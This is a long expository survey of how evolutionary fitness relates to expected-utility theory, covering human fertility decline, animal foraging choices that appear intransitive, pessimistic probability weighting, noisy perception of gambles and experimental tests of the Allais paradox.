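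Small families could still be favoured in the long run if they protect a type against disasters that strike all its members at once. Suppose that a type with large, poor families grows by a factor of 1.2 in an ordinary generation but shrinks to a tenth of its size in a famine, while a type with small, rich families grows by 1.1 and shrinks to nine tenths. If famine strikes one generation in twenty, the long-run growth factors are about 1.06 for the large families and 1.09 for the small ones. A study of four generations would have an 81 per cent chance of including no famine, in which case the large families would have pulled ahead by 42 per cent. The Swedish records neither rule this out nor support it, and the argument requires rich families to be far safer in a disaster than poor ones. On present evidence, Kaplan's explanation is better.

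### Have people's desires changed, or only the results?

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, by Kaj Sotala, disputes the familiar story that evolution designed people to maximise fitness and that people then stopped doing so. Sotala and the writers he criticises, including Yudkowsky, are mainly interested in what the story implies for artificial intelligence, but they also disagree about what selection does.

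Sotala imagines a breeder who likes light-coloured moths and lets all of them breed, but only some of the darker ones. Each copy of the gene variant for light colour leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the variant for dark colour leaves 32.5. These numbers are the fitnesses of the two variants, but the breeder is selecting for lightness, and the numbers only measure how strongly. Sotala thinks that natural selection also favours particular traits rather than fitness itself, and that which traits it favours depends on the environment. Selection favoured dark moths when soot blackened English cities, and light ones again when the air became cleaner.

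A reader replied in the comments that natural selection does not favour colours arbitrarily. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because birds found them less easily, and light moths spread in clean air for the same reason. The breeder first chooses a colour, which determines which moths are fit, whereas in nature the favoured colour depends on which moths survive in their surroundings.

Survival and reproduction explain which moth colour spreads, and we could not predict the change without them. But this does not mean that a moth, or a person, has fitness as a goal.

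Sotala also argues that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Among foraging peoples, the Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children because parents could not carry and feed them on the move, and 54 of the 141 births in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Farmers, for whom children are useful workers, have larger families. So in Sotala's view, evolution gave people many desires, including a desire for children, and a complicated way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. Modern people still have these desires and weigh them in the same way. In one survey from 2022, 78 per cent of respondents had children or wanted them.

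This is good evidence that people's desires have changed less than their birth rates, but not that those desires still serve reproduction. A forager who gives up one child may save two others, whereas the Swedes who had small families ended up with fewer descendants. Sotala accepts the weaker claim that a desire persists even when its effects on fitness have changed, and rejects only the claim that modern behaviour is unrelated to what selection favoured.

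### Sterelny on the move from fitness to utility

If people's desires have been fairly stable, why did they serve reproduction so much better in the past? Anthropologists have explained much about life in small, traditional societies by assuming that people act as if they were maximising fitness. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, for instance, mothers space their births widely because they often move camp and cannot carry two small children. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, researchers in this field have assumed that the same approach would work badly in industrial societies, because birth rates there are low and many people have no children.

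In *From fitness to utility*, Sterelny offers an explanation that depends on culture as well as genes. A !Kung mother wants well-fed and well-behaved children rather than as many grandchildren as possible, and getting what she wants raises her fitness. For this to work, people need the right goals and good information about how to reach them. Sterelny argues that traditional societies filtered both. Children got their values mostly from their parents and their parents' close associates, so values that reduced reproduction became rarer, much as harmful genes do. Communities with harmful customs may also have lost out to their neighbours, although Sterelny acknowledges that this kind of group selection is controversial.

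The strength of the first filter depends on how much children learn their values from their parents. Suppose that half of all adults hold a value that reduces their average number of surviving children from 2 to 1.5. If children always adopt their parents' values, only about 5 per cent of the population still hold it after ten generations. If each child instead copies an adult chosen at random from the whole community, half of the population still hold it on average, because having more children no longer spreads a parent's values.

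Sterelny thinks the rise of large, complex societies moved people towards this second case. Children now learn from teachers, friends and strangers, who differ from the children's parents far more than the neighbours in a small band did.

Large societies have not damaged people's ability to get what they want in the same way, because people can correct mistaken beliefs through experience. Someone who misjudges the weather gets wet and can do better next time. But someone whose values reduce their fitness gets no such signal, because their projects can all succeed and, from their point of view, nothing has gone wrong. Sterelny concludes that "utility is decoupled from fitness" and that people changed from maximisers of fitness into maximisers of utility.

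He claims only that people make effective decisions in important and familiar cases, not in every part of life. He disagrees with the economist and philosopher Don Ross, who thinks that selection will eventually remove values that reduce fitness. The Uppsala data are compatible with Ross's view. People from the largest families had slightly higher long-term fitness than people from the smallest, so a wish for many children would slowly spread if parents reliably passed it on to their children.

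Sterelny's argument is about whether people pursue their goals effectively. They can do that while violating the independence axiom, so the argument does not show that they maximise *expected* utility in particular.

### Consistent preferences that reduce reproduction

People who obey the axioms of expected utility theory may want few children or none. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, the economist Gary Becker brought family size into economics by assuming that parents value both the number of their children and the children's "quality", roughly how much they invest in each child. If their income rises, such parents may spend the extra money on the children they have instead of having more.

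Suppose that a couple with one child would most like to have two. Let two children have a utility of 1, three a utility of 0.7 and one a utility of 0.6. A clinic offers them a choice of fertility treatments:

- The first gives a 60 per cent chance of one more child and otherwise none.
- The second gives a 50 per cent chance of one more child, a 30 per cent chance of twins and a 20 per cent chance of none.

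The first treatment has an expected utility of 0.84 and the second 0.83, so the couple choose the first. They can expect 0.6 more children from the first treatment and 1.1 from the second, so maximising expected utility leaves them with 0.5 fewer expected children.

The same holds for the forager whose expected number of offspring was the square root of its food. If the environment changes so that extra food no longer adds offspring, a descendant that inherits the same utility function will still value food by its square root and rank food gambles by expected utility. Low birth rates therefore refute the claim that people's utility is reproductive success, but not the claim that people maximise expected utility.

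A change in how many children people want does not show that their preferences are inconsistent. A couple may want six children on a farm but only three if they have to carry them from camp to camp. Having another child who can help on the farm is a different outcome from having another child to carry, so a single utility function can value the two differently. The complicated weighing of desires that Sotala describes could fit expected utility theory in this way, although Sotala's argument does not show that it does.

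### Useful rules that conflict in a new environment

A new environment can also expose inconsistencies in preferences that were previously harmless. Imagine two animals whose ancestors ate fruit and meat. For those ancestors, larger pieces of food were always more nourishing, and larger fruits were always sweeter.

The first animal values food by its weight. The second follows two rules instead of using a single scale. If both foods are sweet, it takes the sweeter one. Otherwise, it takes the larger one. In the old environment the sweeter of two fruits was also the larger, so both animals always took the larger food. Each of the second animal's rules helped it reproduce, and selection did not favour either animal over the other.

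Now both animals move to a town, where they find a slightly sweet 500-gram melon, a 200-gram steak that is not sweet, and a very sweet 50-gram piece of toffee.

The first animal prefers the melon to the steak and the steak to the toffee. This may be bad for it, since a melon is mostly water and the steak would nourish it better. But its preferences are consistent, and they extend to gambles. If its utility is weight, it prefers a 40 per cent chance of the melon, with the toffee otherwise, to the steak for certain, because the gamble's expected utility is 230 and the steak's is 200.

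The second animal takes the toffee over the melon because the toffee is sweeter. It chooses by size in the other two pairs, taking the melon over the steak and the steak over the toffee. These choices violate transitivity, so no utility function can represent them. The animal would even give up a little food each time to exchange toffee for steak, steak for melon and melon for toffee, which would leave it with the toffee it started with and less food overall.

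So rules that each served reproduction, and that agreed while their cues occurred together, can conflict once the environment separates those cues. Past selection could not have removed this conflict, because the conflict did not arise in the environments where that selection took place.

This limits what an evolutionary argument can show about modern people. Even if our ancestors' choices satisfied all the axioms, their descendants' choices in supermarkets, casinos and laboratories would satisfy them only if people inherited something like the first animal's scale. To find out whether they did, we would have to observe how people choose in unfamiliar situations, since the two animals make the same choices in familiar ones.

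Unlike the second animal, people can notice that their desires conflict and try to change them. Sterelny, for example, stopped taking sugar in tea and coffee for his health, and eventually lost the desire for it.

### When preferences themselves change

Changes of this kind lead to another difference between fitness and utility. *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (Schulz, 2014) compares two ways a poor match between a creature and its world can disappear.

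Biologists speak of niche construction when organisms alter their surroundings to suit themselves. Prairie dogs that suffer from sudden changes in temperature could evolve to tolerate them, but they can also dig tunnels, where the temperature is steadier. Philosophers and economists speak of adaptive preferences when people alter what they want to suit the world. Someone who wants a new car can save up for one, or can come to prefer the old car. ("Adaptive" here means only that the preferences adjust to circumstances, not that they evolved.)

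If the prairie dogs average 2 offspring without tunnels and 2.4 with them, after accounting for the effort of digging, then selection favours digging. We can compare the two numbers because both are counts of offspring.

We cannot make this comparison with utilities, because the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. If we give the preferred car a utility of 1 and the other car 0, the old car's utility rises from 0 to 1 after the change of heart. But we could equally well give the old car a utility of 100 before the change and 5 after it, as long as each function still ranks the cars correctly. The owner can use expected utility theory to choose given either set of preferences, but not to work out whether it would be better to have the other set.

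One could add a rule that makes the functions comparable, for instance by always giving a person's best option a utility of 1 and their worst a 0, or by measuring pleasure in the brain. Schulz thinks such rules are reasonable only in some cases, because utilities can represent anything from pleasure to moral conviction, whereas fitness always concerns reproduction.

He illustrates the difference with marriage. Suppose people leave the most descendants by changing their circumstances, perhaps by marrying, so that staying with their present partner becomes the best strategy. It does not follow that coming to prefer this partner to all others would maximise their utility. Comparing utility under the old and new preferences would have meaning only if we could measure both on one scale.

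Schulz concludes that natural selection and rational choice lead to the same outcome only under three conditions. First, fitness and utility must rank the options in the same order. Second, there must be only one utility function, or the different functions must be comparable. Third, the outcome must not be affected by a difference in how selection and rational choice work. Selection improves traits in small steps and can get stuck at a solution that is better only than its near neighbours, whereas an ideally rational agent picks the best available option.

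When choices are risky, the first condition requires utility to rank gambles, as well as certain outcomes, in the same order as fitness. Suppose a person's utility is the square of their number of children. This person always prefers more children to fewer, so they rank certain outcomes by number of offspring. But they would choose an even chance of three children or none, which has an expected utility of 4.5, over two children for certain, which has a utility of 4. A type that maximises expected offspring would choose the two children, because the gamble yields only 1.5 on average. Both maximise expected utility and prefer more children to fewer, but under independent risk selection favours only the type that maximises expected offspring.

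## Can selection favour choices that break the expected-utility axioms?

An animal that maximises its fitness can still make choices that appear inconsistent with one another. Whether this makes it irrational depends on which sense of "rational" is meant, and the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguishes three. A creature is biologically rational if its behaviour maximises its fitness across the kinds of circumstances in which its ancestors evolved. It is economically rational if its choices are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. It is philosophically rational if it reaches its beliefs and decisions by good reasoning, whatever those decisions are.

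A cockroach that runs from a gust of air is biologically rational without reasoning. The couple who chose the fertility treatment with fewer expected children were economically but not biologically rational. Huneman and Martens (2017) examine the opposite combination, animals whose choices promote their fitness but violate the economic axioms.

### Reserves and later choices

An option's value depends partly on the chooser's state. If an experimenter offers one pair of foods to hungry birds and another pair to well-fed birds, the choices may be inconsistent with each other, even though each is sensible. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports that an inferior third option changed starlings' choices only when the birds' states differed between the tests.

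In 2007, Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed that an animal can violate transitivity while maximising its fitness, if its best choice depends on its energy reserves and the same options will be available again. For example, suppose that a bird with no reserves can feed twice before dark and needs 3 units of food to survive the night. There are three foods:

- Food A gives 3 units with a 30 per cent chance and otherwise nothing.
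- Food B gives 2 units with a 70 per cent chance and otherwise nothing.
- Food C gives 2 units with a 20 per cent chance and otherwise 1 unit.

If only A and B are available, the bird should start with B. B gives it a 70 per cent chance of getting 2 units, and it can then try B again for the last unit. If B fails the first time, only A can save the bird. Its chance of survival is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. The table gives the chance of survival for each first choice, assuming the best second choice.

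| Foods available | Starting with A | Starting with B | Starting with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 51% | 58% | – |
| B and C | – | 70% | 76% |
| A and C | 51% | – | 44% |
| A, B and C | 51% | 79% | 76% |

The bird should therefore start with B rather than A, with C rather than B, and with A rather than C. An observer who treated these first choices as preferences would conclude that they violate transitivity.

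The last row shows another apparent inconsistency. When A is added to B and C, the bird should switch from C to B, although it does not start with A. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice among the others unless the chooser takes the new one. (This principle differs from the independence axiom, which concerns gambles.) Adding A changes the best choice because the bird can use A as a last resort if B fails.

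Both violations disappear if we treat the bird's options as plans for the whole afternoon. "B, then B again if it succeeds and A if it fails" is one plan, and "C, then B or C as needed" is another. If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the bird always chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, so its choices among plans satisfy all four axioms. The bird is both biologically and economically rational, and its choices look irrational only when each meal is recorded as a separate choice.

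### Foods that disappear

Later choices also matter for reasons other than reserves. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) models an animal that maximises its long-term rate of food intake while foods come and go. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* reports that, for some foods and some chances of their appearing or vanishing, the animal does best by choosing B over A, C over B and A over C.

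A case without any chance in it shows why. Suppose that an animal can always gather 1 unit of food a minute elsewhere, and that it comes across some of these foods:

- Food A contains 18 units, takes 6 minutes to eat and disappears after 3 minutes unless the animal has started on it.
- Food B contains 5 units, takes 2 minutes to eat and disappears after 5 minutes.
- Food C contains 10 units, takes 4 minutes to eat and disappears after 1 minute.

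A is worth 12 units, B 3 and C 6, after subtracting what the animal could have gathered elsewhere in the same time. When A and B are present, the animal should start with B, because A will still be there 2 minutes later and it can eat both, whereas B would be gone if it started with A. When B and C are present, it should start with C for the same reason. When A and C are present, eating either one means losing the other, so it should take A. These choices match those in BioEd Online's report.

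The cycle depends on how long the foods take to eat. If all three took equally long, the animal should always start with the food it would lose most by delaying, and this ranking would contain no cycle. University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* makes the same connection using fruits that take different times to eat, and gives another example of a small developer who renovates one house at a time. The developer cannot rule out house A just because house B is better when only those two are available, since adding a third house may make A the best one to buy.

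*The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about the 2014 model, objects to calling such behaviour irrational. The supposedly irrelevant option is relevant once we include the animal's expectations about which foods will be available later. The axioms can still be tested under this description, because a biologist can measure eating times and rates of disappearance before observing any choices. In the example, the animal ranks "B followed by A" above "A alone", and "C followed by B" above "B alone". The same utility function, total food minus the food it could have gathered elsewhere, applies to every pair.

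Such a redescription doesn't always work, because an animal may follow a useful rule in situations where it no longer helps. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered starlings two options with different chances of delayed food. The birds strongly preferred the option with the lower chance if choosing it immediately revealed whether food would come. They couldn't use this information, so their preference lost them food.

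The same preference would get the birds more food if they could use the information, as a predator does when it abandons a hopeless chase. Suppose that a chase lasts 10 minutes and finding new prey takes 1 minute. If half of all chases succeed but the predator never knows which, it gets a meal every 22 minutes on average. If only a fifth succeed but the predator can tell at once, it abandons the rest and gets a meal every 15 minutes on average. The starlings' preference is therefore biologically rational in Kacelnik's sense, which refers to the circumstances in which the preference evolved. But in the laboratory the birds choose a smaller chance of the same food over a larger one, which violates expected utility theory if only the food counts as a prize.

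Huneman and Martens argue that some apparent conflicts between biological and economic rationality involve no violation of the axioms, and that others have no adaptive solution. The bird with two meals before dark is an example of the first kind.

### Pessimism as a correction for shared risk

Herders in dry northern Kenya can keep goats or camels. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, even after counting the many goats that die in droughts. Yet the herders keep both, and shift sharply towards camels once they are rich enough. A household with mostly camels has a nearly 70 per cent chance of lasting in the long term, compared with 0.4 per cent for one with only goats.

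In 2020, Michael Price and James Holland Jones used this case to introduce a model of how selection could favour distorted decision weights. An animal that judged its options by their average number of offspring would overlook the danger that a single generation without offspring ends its lineage. Price and Jones propose that selection corrects this mistake by favouring animals that give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant.

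Their model makes three assumptions:

- Selection favours the type with the highest long-run growth rate in a population of mixed ages, where births and deaths at each age can vary from year to year.
- Animals value food and other goods by their effect on births or survival at each age. These values can't take account of how much births and survival vary from year to year.
- Selection can also shape the weights with which an animal combines the values of possible outcomes.

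If only one birth rate varies, the long-run growth rate is approximately

log λ − s²σ²/(2λ²).

Here λ is the factor by which the population would grow each year if the birth rate stayed at its average, σ² is the variance of the birth rate, and s measures how strongly λ responds to changes in the birth rate. The variance term is always subtracted, as in Gillespie's formula for shared risk.

They model the animal's decisions with rank-dependent utility theory, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982. A theory that simply replaces each probability with a weight can imply that people will choose an option that is certain to be worse. For instance, if a person gives every 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.15, a gamble with ten equally likely prizes of between $9.01 and $9.10 will seem worth more than $13, so the person would choose it over $10 for certain.

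Rank-dependent theory avoids this by weighting cumulative probabilities. Arrange the outcomes from best to worst, and let θᵢ be the probability of getting outcome i or something better. The weight of outcome i is

w(θᵢ) − w(θᵢ₋₁),

where θ₀ = 0 and w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If w(θ) = θ, the weights equal the probabilities and the person maximises expected utility. If w(θ) is never above θ and sometimes below it, the person is pessimistic, because good outcomes receive too little weight in total. Okasha points out that weights of this kind can make a person risk-averse even if their utility curve is a straight line.

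Quiggin proved that for a person with an increasing, concave utility function, pessimism is equivalent to valuing gambles at or below their expected utility. Price and Jones combine this theorem with the formula for growth. Variation reduces an option's fitness below what its average suggests, so an animal that starts from averages needs to lower its valuation, which it can do by using pessimistic weights.

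For the foragers who all raised nine offspring or all raised one, the correction can exactly match the factor of 3 by which their type grew. An animal with w(θ) = θ² gives the good outcome a weight of ¼ and the bad one ¾, so it values the gamble at 3. If the bad outcome were no offspring, the right weight for the good outcome would be zero.

But no single weighting function is right for every gamble. If everybody raised six offspring or everybody raised four, the geometric mean would be about 4.9, and the good outcome would need a weight of about 0.45 instead of ¼. Price and Jones accept that the best degree of pessimism depends on the gambles an animal faces, but their model does imply that the correction should be towards pessimism.

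### What pessimism costs

An animal with pessimistic weights can violate the independence axiom. Suppose an animal with w(θ) = θ² can choose between the shared gamble on nine offspring or one and a certain 3.5. It chooses the 3.5, which selection also favours. Now suppose a coin is tossed first for the whole population. If it lands heads, every animal gets nine offspring, and if it lands tails, each gets the option it chose.

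The gamble now gives a 75 per cent chance of nine offspring, and the animal values it at 5.5. It values the other option, an even chance of nine or 3.5, at about 4.9. So it switches to the gamble, and this switch violates the axiom. The growth factors are 5.2 for the gamble and 5.6 for the other option, so selection does not favour the switch.

An animal with logarithmic utility and undistorted probabilities would choose correctly both times and satisfy the axioms. When all risk is shared, the case for pessimistic weights therefore assumes that the animal's values cannot reflect variation between years. Price and Jones think that an animal can estimate its average number of offspring far more easily than the fitness of a strategy. This is plausible, but selection could have made the animal cautious by bending its utility curve, and the animal would not have to estimate anything. Neither pessimistic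 weights nor a bent utility curve is enough when shared and independent risks are combined.

The violation here is real, since the animal's reversal slows its type's growth however fully the options are described. The pessimistic weights could still be biologically rational as a correction, because an animal that maximised its average number of offspring would wrongly take the gamble both times, whereas the pessimistic animal is wrong only once. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues distinguish biases in cognition, which can be optimal, from biases in outcomes, which cannot. Pessimistic weights are a bias in cognition, and how well they serve an animal depends on how often they improve its choices. They need not make the animal philosophically irrational either, because it could know the true odds and still treat bad outcomes as more important.

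For independent risks in a large population, pessimism only does harm, so Price and Jones's model explains caution about private gambles only if people treat them as if they were shared.

Experiments have also found that people tend to overweight small chances of very good outcomes, which is not pessimism. Price and Jones reply that the usual methods do not cleanly separate a person's decision weights from the curvature of their utility function.

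Competition may also favour choices that do not maximise the average payoff. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* models populations that differ in their attitudes to risk, in how they weight probabilities and in how randomly they choose. It suggests that risk neutrality may be best for predicting steady payoffs, but that risky preferences may become competitive when selection is stronger.

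### Sorting outcomes into bins

In the models so far, animals see exactly what each option offers. Real nervous systems are noisy, and Robson and Robalino ask which utility function is best for an animal that cannot make fine distinctions. They compare this to measuring an unknown voltage with a meter. If the meter's range is too high, the needle barely moves, and if it is too low, the needle sticks at the top.

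In their model, an animal chooses between two sure outcomes, such as two amounts of food, drawn independently from the same distribution. The animal has N thresholds, which divide the possible amounts into N + 1 bins, and it can see only which bin an amount belongs to. If the two amounts are in different bins, it takes the larger one. If they are in the same bin, it chooses at random and is wrong half the time.

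Let qₙ be the probability that an amount falls in bin n. Both amounts fall in that bin with probability qₙ², so the overall probability of a mistake is

½(q₁² + q₂² + … + q_{N+1}²).

The probabilities of the bins add up to 1, and a sum of squares with a fixed total is smallest when all the terms are equal. The animal therefore makes the fewest mistakes when every bin has a probability of 1/(N + 1). The probability of a mistake is then

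½ × (N + 1) × 1/(N + 1)² = 1/(2(N + 1)).

With one threshold, the best position is the median, and the animal is wrong 25 per cent of the time. If the threshold were at the 90th percentile instead, most pairs would fall in the lower bin and the animal would be wrong 41 per cent of the time. With nine thresholds, the best positions are the deciles, which divide the distribution into ten equally likely parts, and the animal is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

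The number of thresholds below an amount can serve as its utility. As the number of thresholds grows, this utility, suitably scaled, approaches the amount's percentile rank. For example, the utility of an amount larger than 80 per cent of those the animal encounters approaches 0.8. The utility curve is steep where amounts are common and flat where they are rare, so the animal distinguishes better between common amounts.

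### When circumstances shift

The best thresholds depend on which amounts the animal usually encounters, so they should move when those amounts change. Robson and Robalino describe a rule for moving them. Whenever an amount falls in a bin, the thresholds on either side of that bin move slightly towards each other. A threshold therefore moves down each time an amount lands in the bin below it, and up each time one lands in the bin above it. It stops drifting when amounts are equally likely to land in either bin. If the steps are small enough, the thresholds settle very close to the best positions, even if the animal knows nothing about the distribution.

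In a simulation with nine thresholds, amounts between 0 and 1 were equally likely for the first 20,000 periods. Large amounts then became much more common, raising the median from 0.5 to about 0.87. On average, an amount exceeded 4.5 of the thresholds before the change and 7.8 immediately after it. The probability of a mistake rose from 5 per cent to almost 14 per cent, because most amounts now fell in the top few bins. As the thresholds adjusted, that probability fell again, and average utility returned to its original level even though the animal was permanently better off.

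The model also produces a liking for growth. If amounts keep rising, the thresholds lag behind them, so a typical amount exceeds more thresholds than it would in a steady environment. Robson and Robalino suggest this may help explain why people like their wages to rise over time.

At any moment, the animal's preferences are complete and transitive, with ties between amounts in the same bin. But no single fixed utility function describes all its choices. Suppose the animal has one threshold, at 0.5. It always chooses 0.6 over 0.4 but picks at random between 0.7 and 0.9. After the threshold moves to 0.87, it always chooses 0.9 over 0.7 but picks at random between 0.4 and 0.6. These choices are consistent if we take into account what the animal has recently encountered, because each set of circumstances then has its own utility function. The animal still makes mistakes, but no other arrangement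 of the same number of thresholds would produce fewer, so it is as biologically rational as its senses allow.

None of this shows that the animal would rank gambles by their expected percentile rank. The model contains only sure outcomes, so the independence axiom, which concerns gambles, does not apply.

### Noisy impressions of gambles

In *Risk Perception*, Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to a choice between a gamble and a sure reward. The gamble pays different rewards in different states of the world, and the chooser knows the probabilities but has only noisy impressions of the rewards. Netzer and colleagues measure rewards in units in which the chooser should be risk-neutral, such as expected offspring under independent risk.

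To form an impression, the chooser thinks of one state and its reward r. An increasing encoding function m converts r into a signal m(r), and the nervous system adds random noise to this signal. The chooser forms many such impressions, a proportion πᵢ of them about state i. These proportions may differ from the true probabilities. For example, someone considering baggage insurance may think about total loss more often than its probability warrants.

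The chooser must then turn the impressions into an estimate of what the gamble is worth. A chooser who believes that every state pays the same will treat all differences between impressions as noise, average them together and convert the average back into a reward. With enough impressions the noise cancels out, and the chooser takes the gamble if

π₁m(r₁) + π₂m(r₂) + … > m(s),

where s is the sure reward. This is the rule of an expected-utility maximiser with m as the utility function and the proportions πᵢ as probabilities. But the chooser has no taste for caution, and the apparent attitude to risk results entirely from the mistaken averaging.

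Suppose m is the square root and a gamble gives nine offspring or one with equal probability. The average signal is 2, which corresponds to four offspring. The chooser therefore prefers a certain 4.5 offspring to the gamble, although the gamble averages five. A chooser who kept the impressions of the two states separate would correctly estimate nine and one, and would take the gamble.

Many choosers fall between these extremes. A traveller may distinguish damaged from undamaged baggage but not degrees of damage. Netzer and colleagues prove that, given enough impressions, such a chooser averages the signals within each group of states, converts each average back into a reward, and then combines the groups using their true probabilities.

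These choosers can violate the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of the independence axiom. Suppose that there are three equally likely states, and that a chooser with the square-root function lumps states 1 and 2 together and thinks of them equally often. Both gambles pay the same amount in state 1. In the other states, they pay as follows:

- Gamble X pays 9 in state 2 and 1 in state 3.
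- Gamble Y pays 1 in state 2 and 9 in state 3.

The two gambles always have the same average, so a chooser who used the rewards correctly would be indifferent between them. This chooser instead values X at 3 and Y at about 3.7 when both pay 1 in state 1, but X at about 6.3 and Y at about 5.7 when both pay 9 there. Its preference switches from Y to X even though only a reward shared by both gambles has changed.

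Satisfying the axioms is therefore a poor guide to how well someone chooses. The chooser who lumps all three states together satisfies them but misjudges the gambles. If this chooser learns to distinguish state 3, some of their estimates become more accurate, but their choices then violate the axioms. A chooser satisfies the axioms and estimates correctly only when they distinguish all the states that matter.

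Describing the gambles more fully does not remove this violation unless the chooser uses the added detail. By the chooser's own standard, preferring X or Y is a mistake, so the choice really is economically irrational. It may still follow from reasonable inference, because someone with good reason to believe that a gamble carries no risk would be right to treat different impressions as noise. Netzer and colleagues expect experience to bring people closer to risk neutrality if it teaches them to distinguish more states.

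In Khaw, Li and Woodford's model, people are cautious about small gambles even though they don't lump states together. They have noisy impressions of sums of money and correct for the noise by moving their estimates towards typical sums, which makes large and small sums seem closer together. If $22 seems only 1.9 times as large as $10, a person will choose a certain $10 over an even chance of $22, although the gamble pays $11 on average. The correction is sensible given the noise, and the caution disappears as impressions become precise. In Netzer and colleagues' model, by contrast, a chooser who lumps states together stays biased however many impressions they form.

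Netzer and colleagues also work out which impressions selection would favour when choosers do separate the states correctly. They assume that rewards and sure alternatives both cluster symmetrically around a typical value. With many impressions, errors are small, so precision matters only when the gamble and the sure reward are almost equally good. Like the percentile function, the best encoding function is S-shaped, steep around typical rewards and flatter for very low and very high ones.

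The chooser should also think about unlikely states more often than those states occur. A very high reward in a likely state makes a gamble obviously attractive, so the chooser does not need to judge the reward precisely. The same reward in an unlikely state hardly affects the average, so the choice can remain close. Extreme rewards are therefore more common in unlikely states when the choice is close. The chooser's impressions of these rewards are the least accurate because they fall on the flat parts of the curve, and extra impressions compensate for this. If a single impression of a state with a 10 per cent probability has twice the error variance of an impression of the other state, the chooser does best to think of the unlikely state about 13.6 per cent of the time.

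In that environment, the chooser distinguishes the states correctly, so it values gambles at their true averages and satisfies the axioms, apart from small errors due to noise. The attitudes to risk appear when descendants with the same encoding function and habit of thinking about rare events face gambles whose states they fail to distinguish. In this model, selection favours the way of forming impressions, and the violations are a by-product of using it in new surroundings.

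## What do experiments show about human and animal choice under risk?

Experiments on risky choice can provide evidence about whether people obey the axioms of expected utility theory, whether they inherit any tendency to violate them, and whether natural selection favoured that tendency. Each question needs its own evidence, because people may have learned the tendency, and an inherited tendency may be a by-product that selection never favoured.

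### The Allais choices

Allais based his attack on the independence axiom on two imaginary choices over prizes in French francs. One choice is between A and B:

- A: 100 million for certain.
- B: a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

The other is between C and D:

- C: an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and otherwise nothing.
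- D: a 10 per cent chance of 500 million and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D, but no utility function fits both choices. With prizes in millions, preferring A to B requires

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C requires

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

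0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100),

which contradicts the result for A and B.

The inconsistency is easier to see if the options are treated as a raffle with 100 tickets. On 89 of the tickets, A and B both pay 100 million, and C and D both pay nothing. On the other 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Someone who prefers A to B but D to C has switched because of the 89 tickets, even though those tickets pay the same whichever option the person chooses within each pair.

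Allais also devised a test with only two prizes. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 people 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, again as imaginary prizes. Eighty per cent preferred the certain 3,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Economists call this switch the common ratio effect. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, dividing the probabilities by four also divides both expected utilities by four, so their order cannot change.

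Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 questions in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated the original results for 94 per cent of the questions, though some effects were weaker.

The pattern with options A to D is less reliable across experimental designs. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern "fragile". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the highest one, and when experimenters list each gamble's overall probabilities instead of describing it in stages. In some other designs it tends to reverse.

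This dependence on presentation is hard to reconcile with the view that the pattern is an evolved taste. Describing a gamble in stages doesn't change its prizes or probabilities, so a taste for particular prizes and probabilities should persist under the new description. But stages can make it easier to see which part two gambles share.

### Noise or preference?

People often choose differently when they face the same options twice, and this inconsistency can look like a violation of the independence axiom. Suppose everybody slightly prefers the certain 3,000, but random errors in judging the options lead 20 per cent of them to take the gamble. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If the errors stay the same size, they now reverse more choices, and about 42 per cent choose the gamble on 4,000. A third of people would then take the safer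 option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, while only 12 per cent would do the reverse. An experimenter could mistake this imbalance for a real preference, even though everybody is maximising expected utility with some random error.

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking people for valuations instead of choices. For example, one could ask people how large a prize must be for an 80 per cent chance of winning it to be as good as $1,600 for certain, and how large it must be for a 20 per cent chance of winning it to be as good as a 25 per cent chance of $1,600. An expected-utility maximiser should give the same answer to both questions, apart from random errors. Among 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of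 a systematic preference behind the common ratio effect.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations are biased too. Without errors, a person whose utility is the square root of money would answer $2,500 to both questions, because 80 per cent of √2,500 equals √1,600. Suppose an error is equally likely to raise or lower the utility of the option with the smaller prize by 4. The answers to the question with the certain $1,600 become $3,025 or $2,025, which average $2,525. Those to the question with the smaller chances become $4,900 or $900, which average $2,900.

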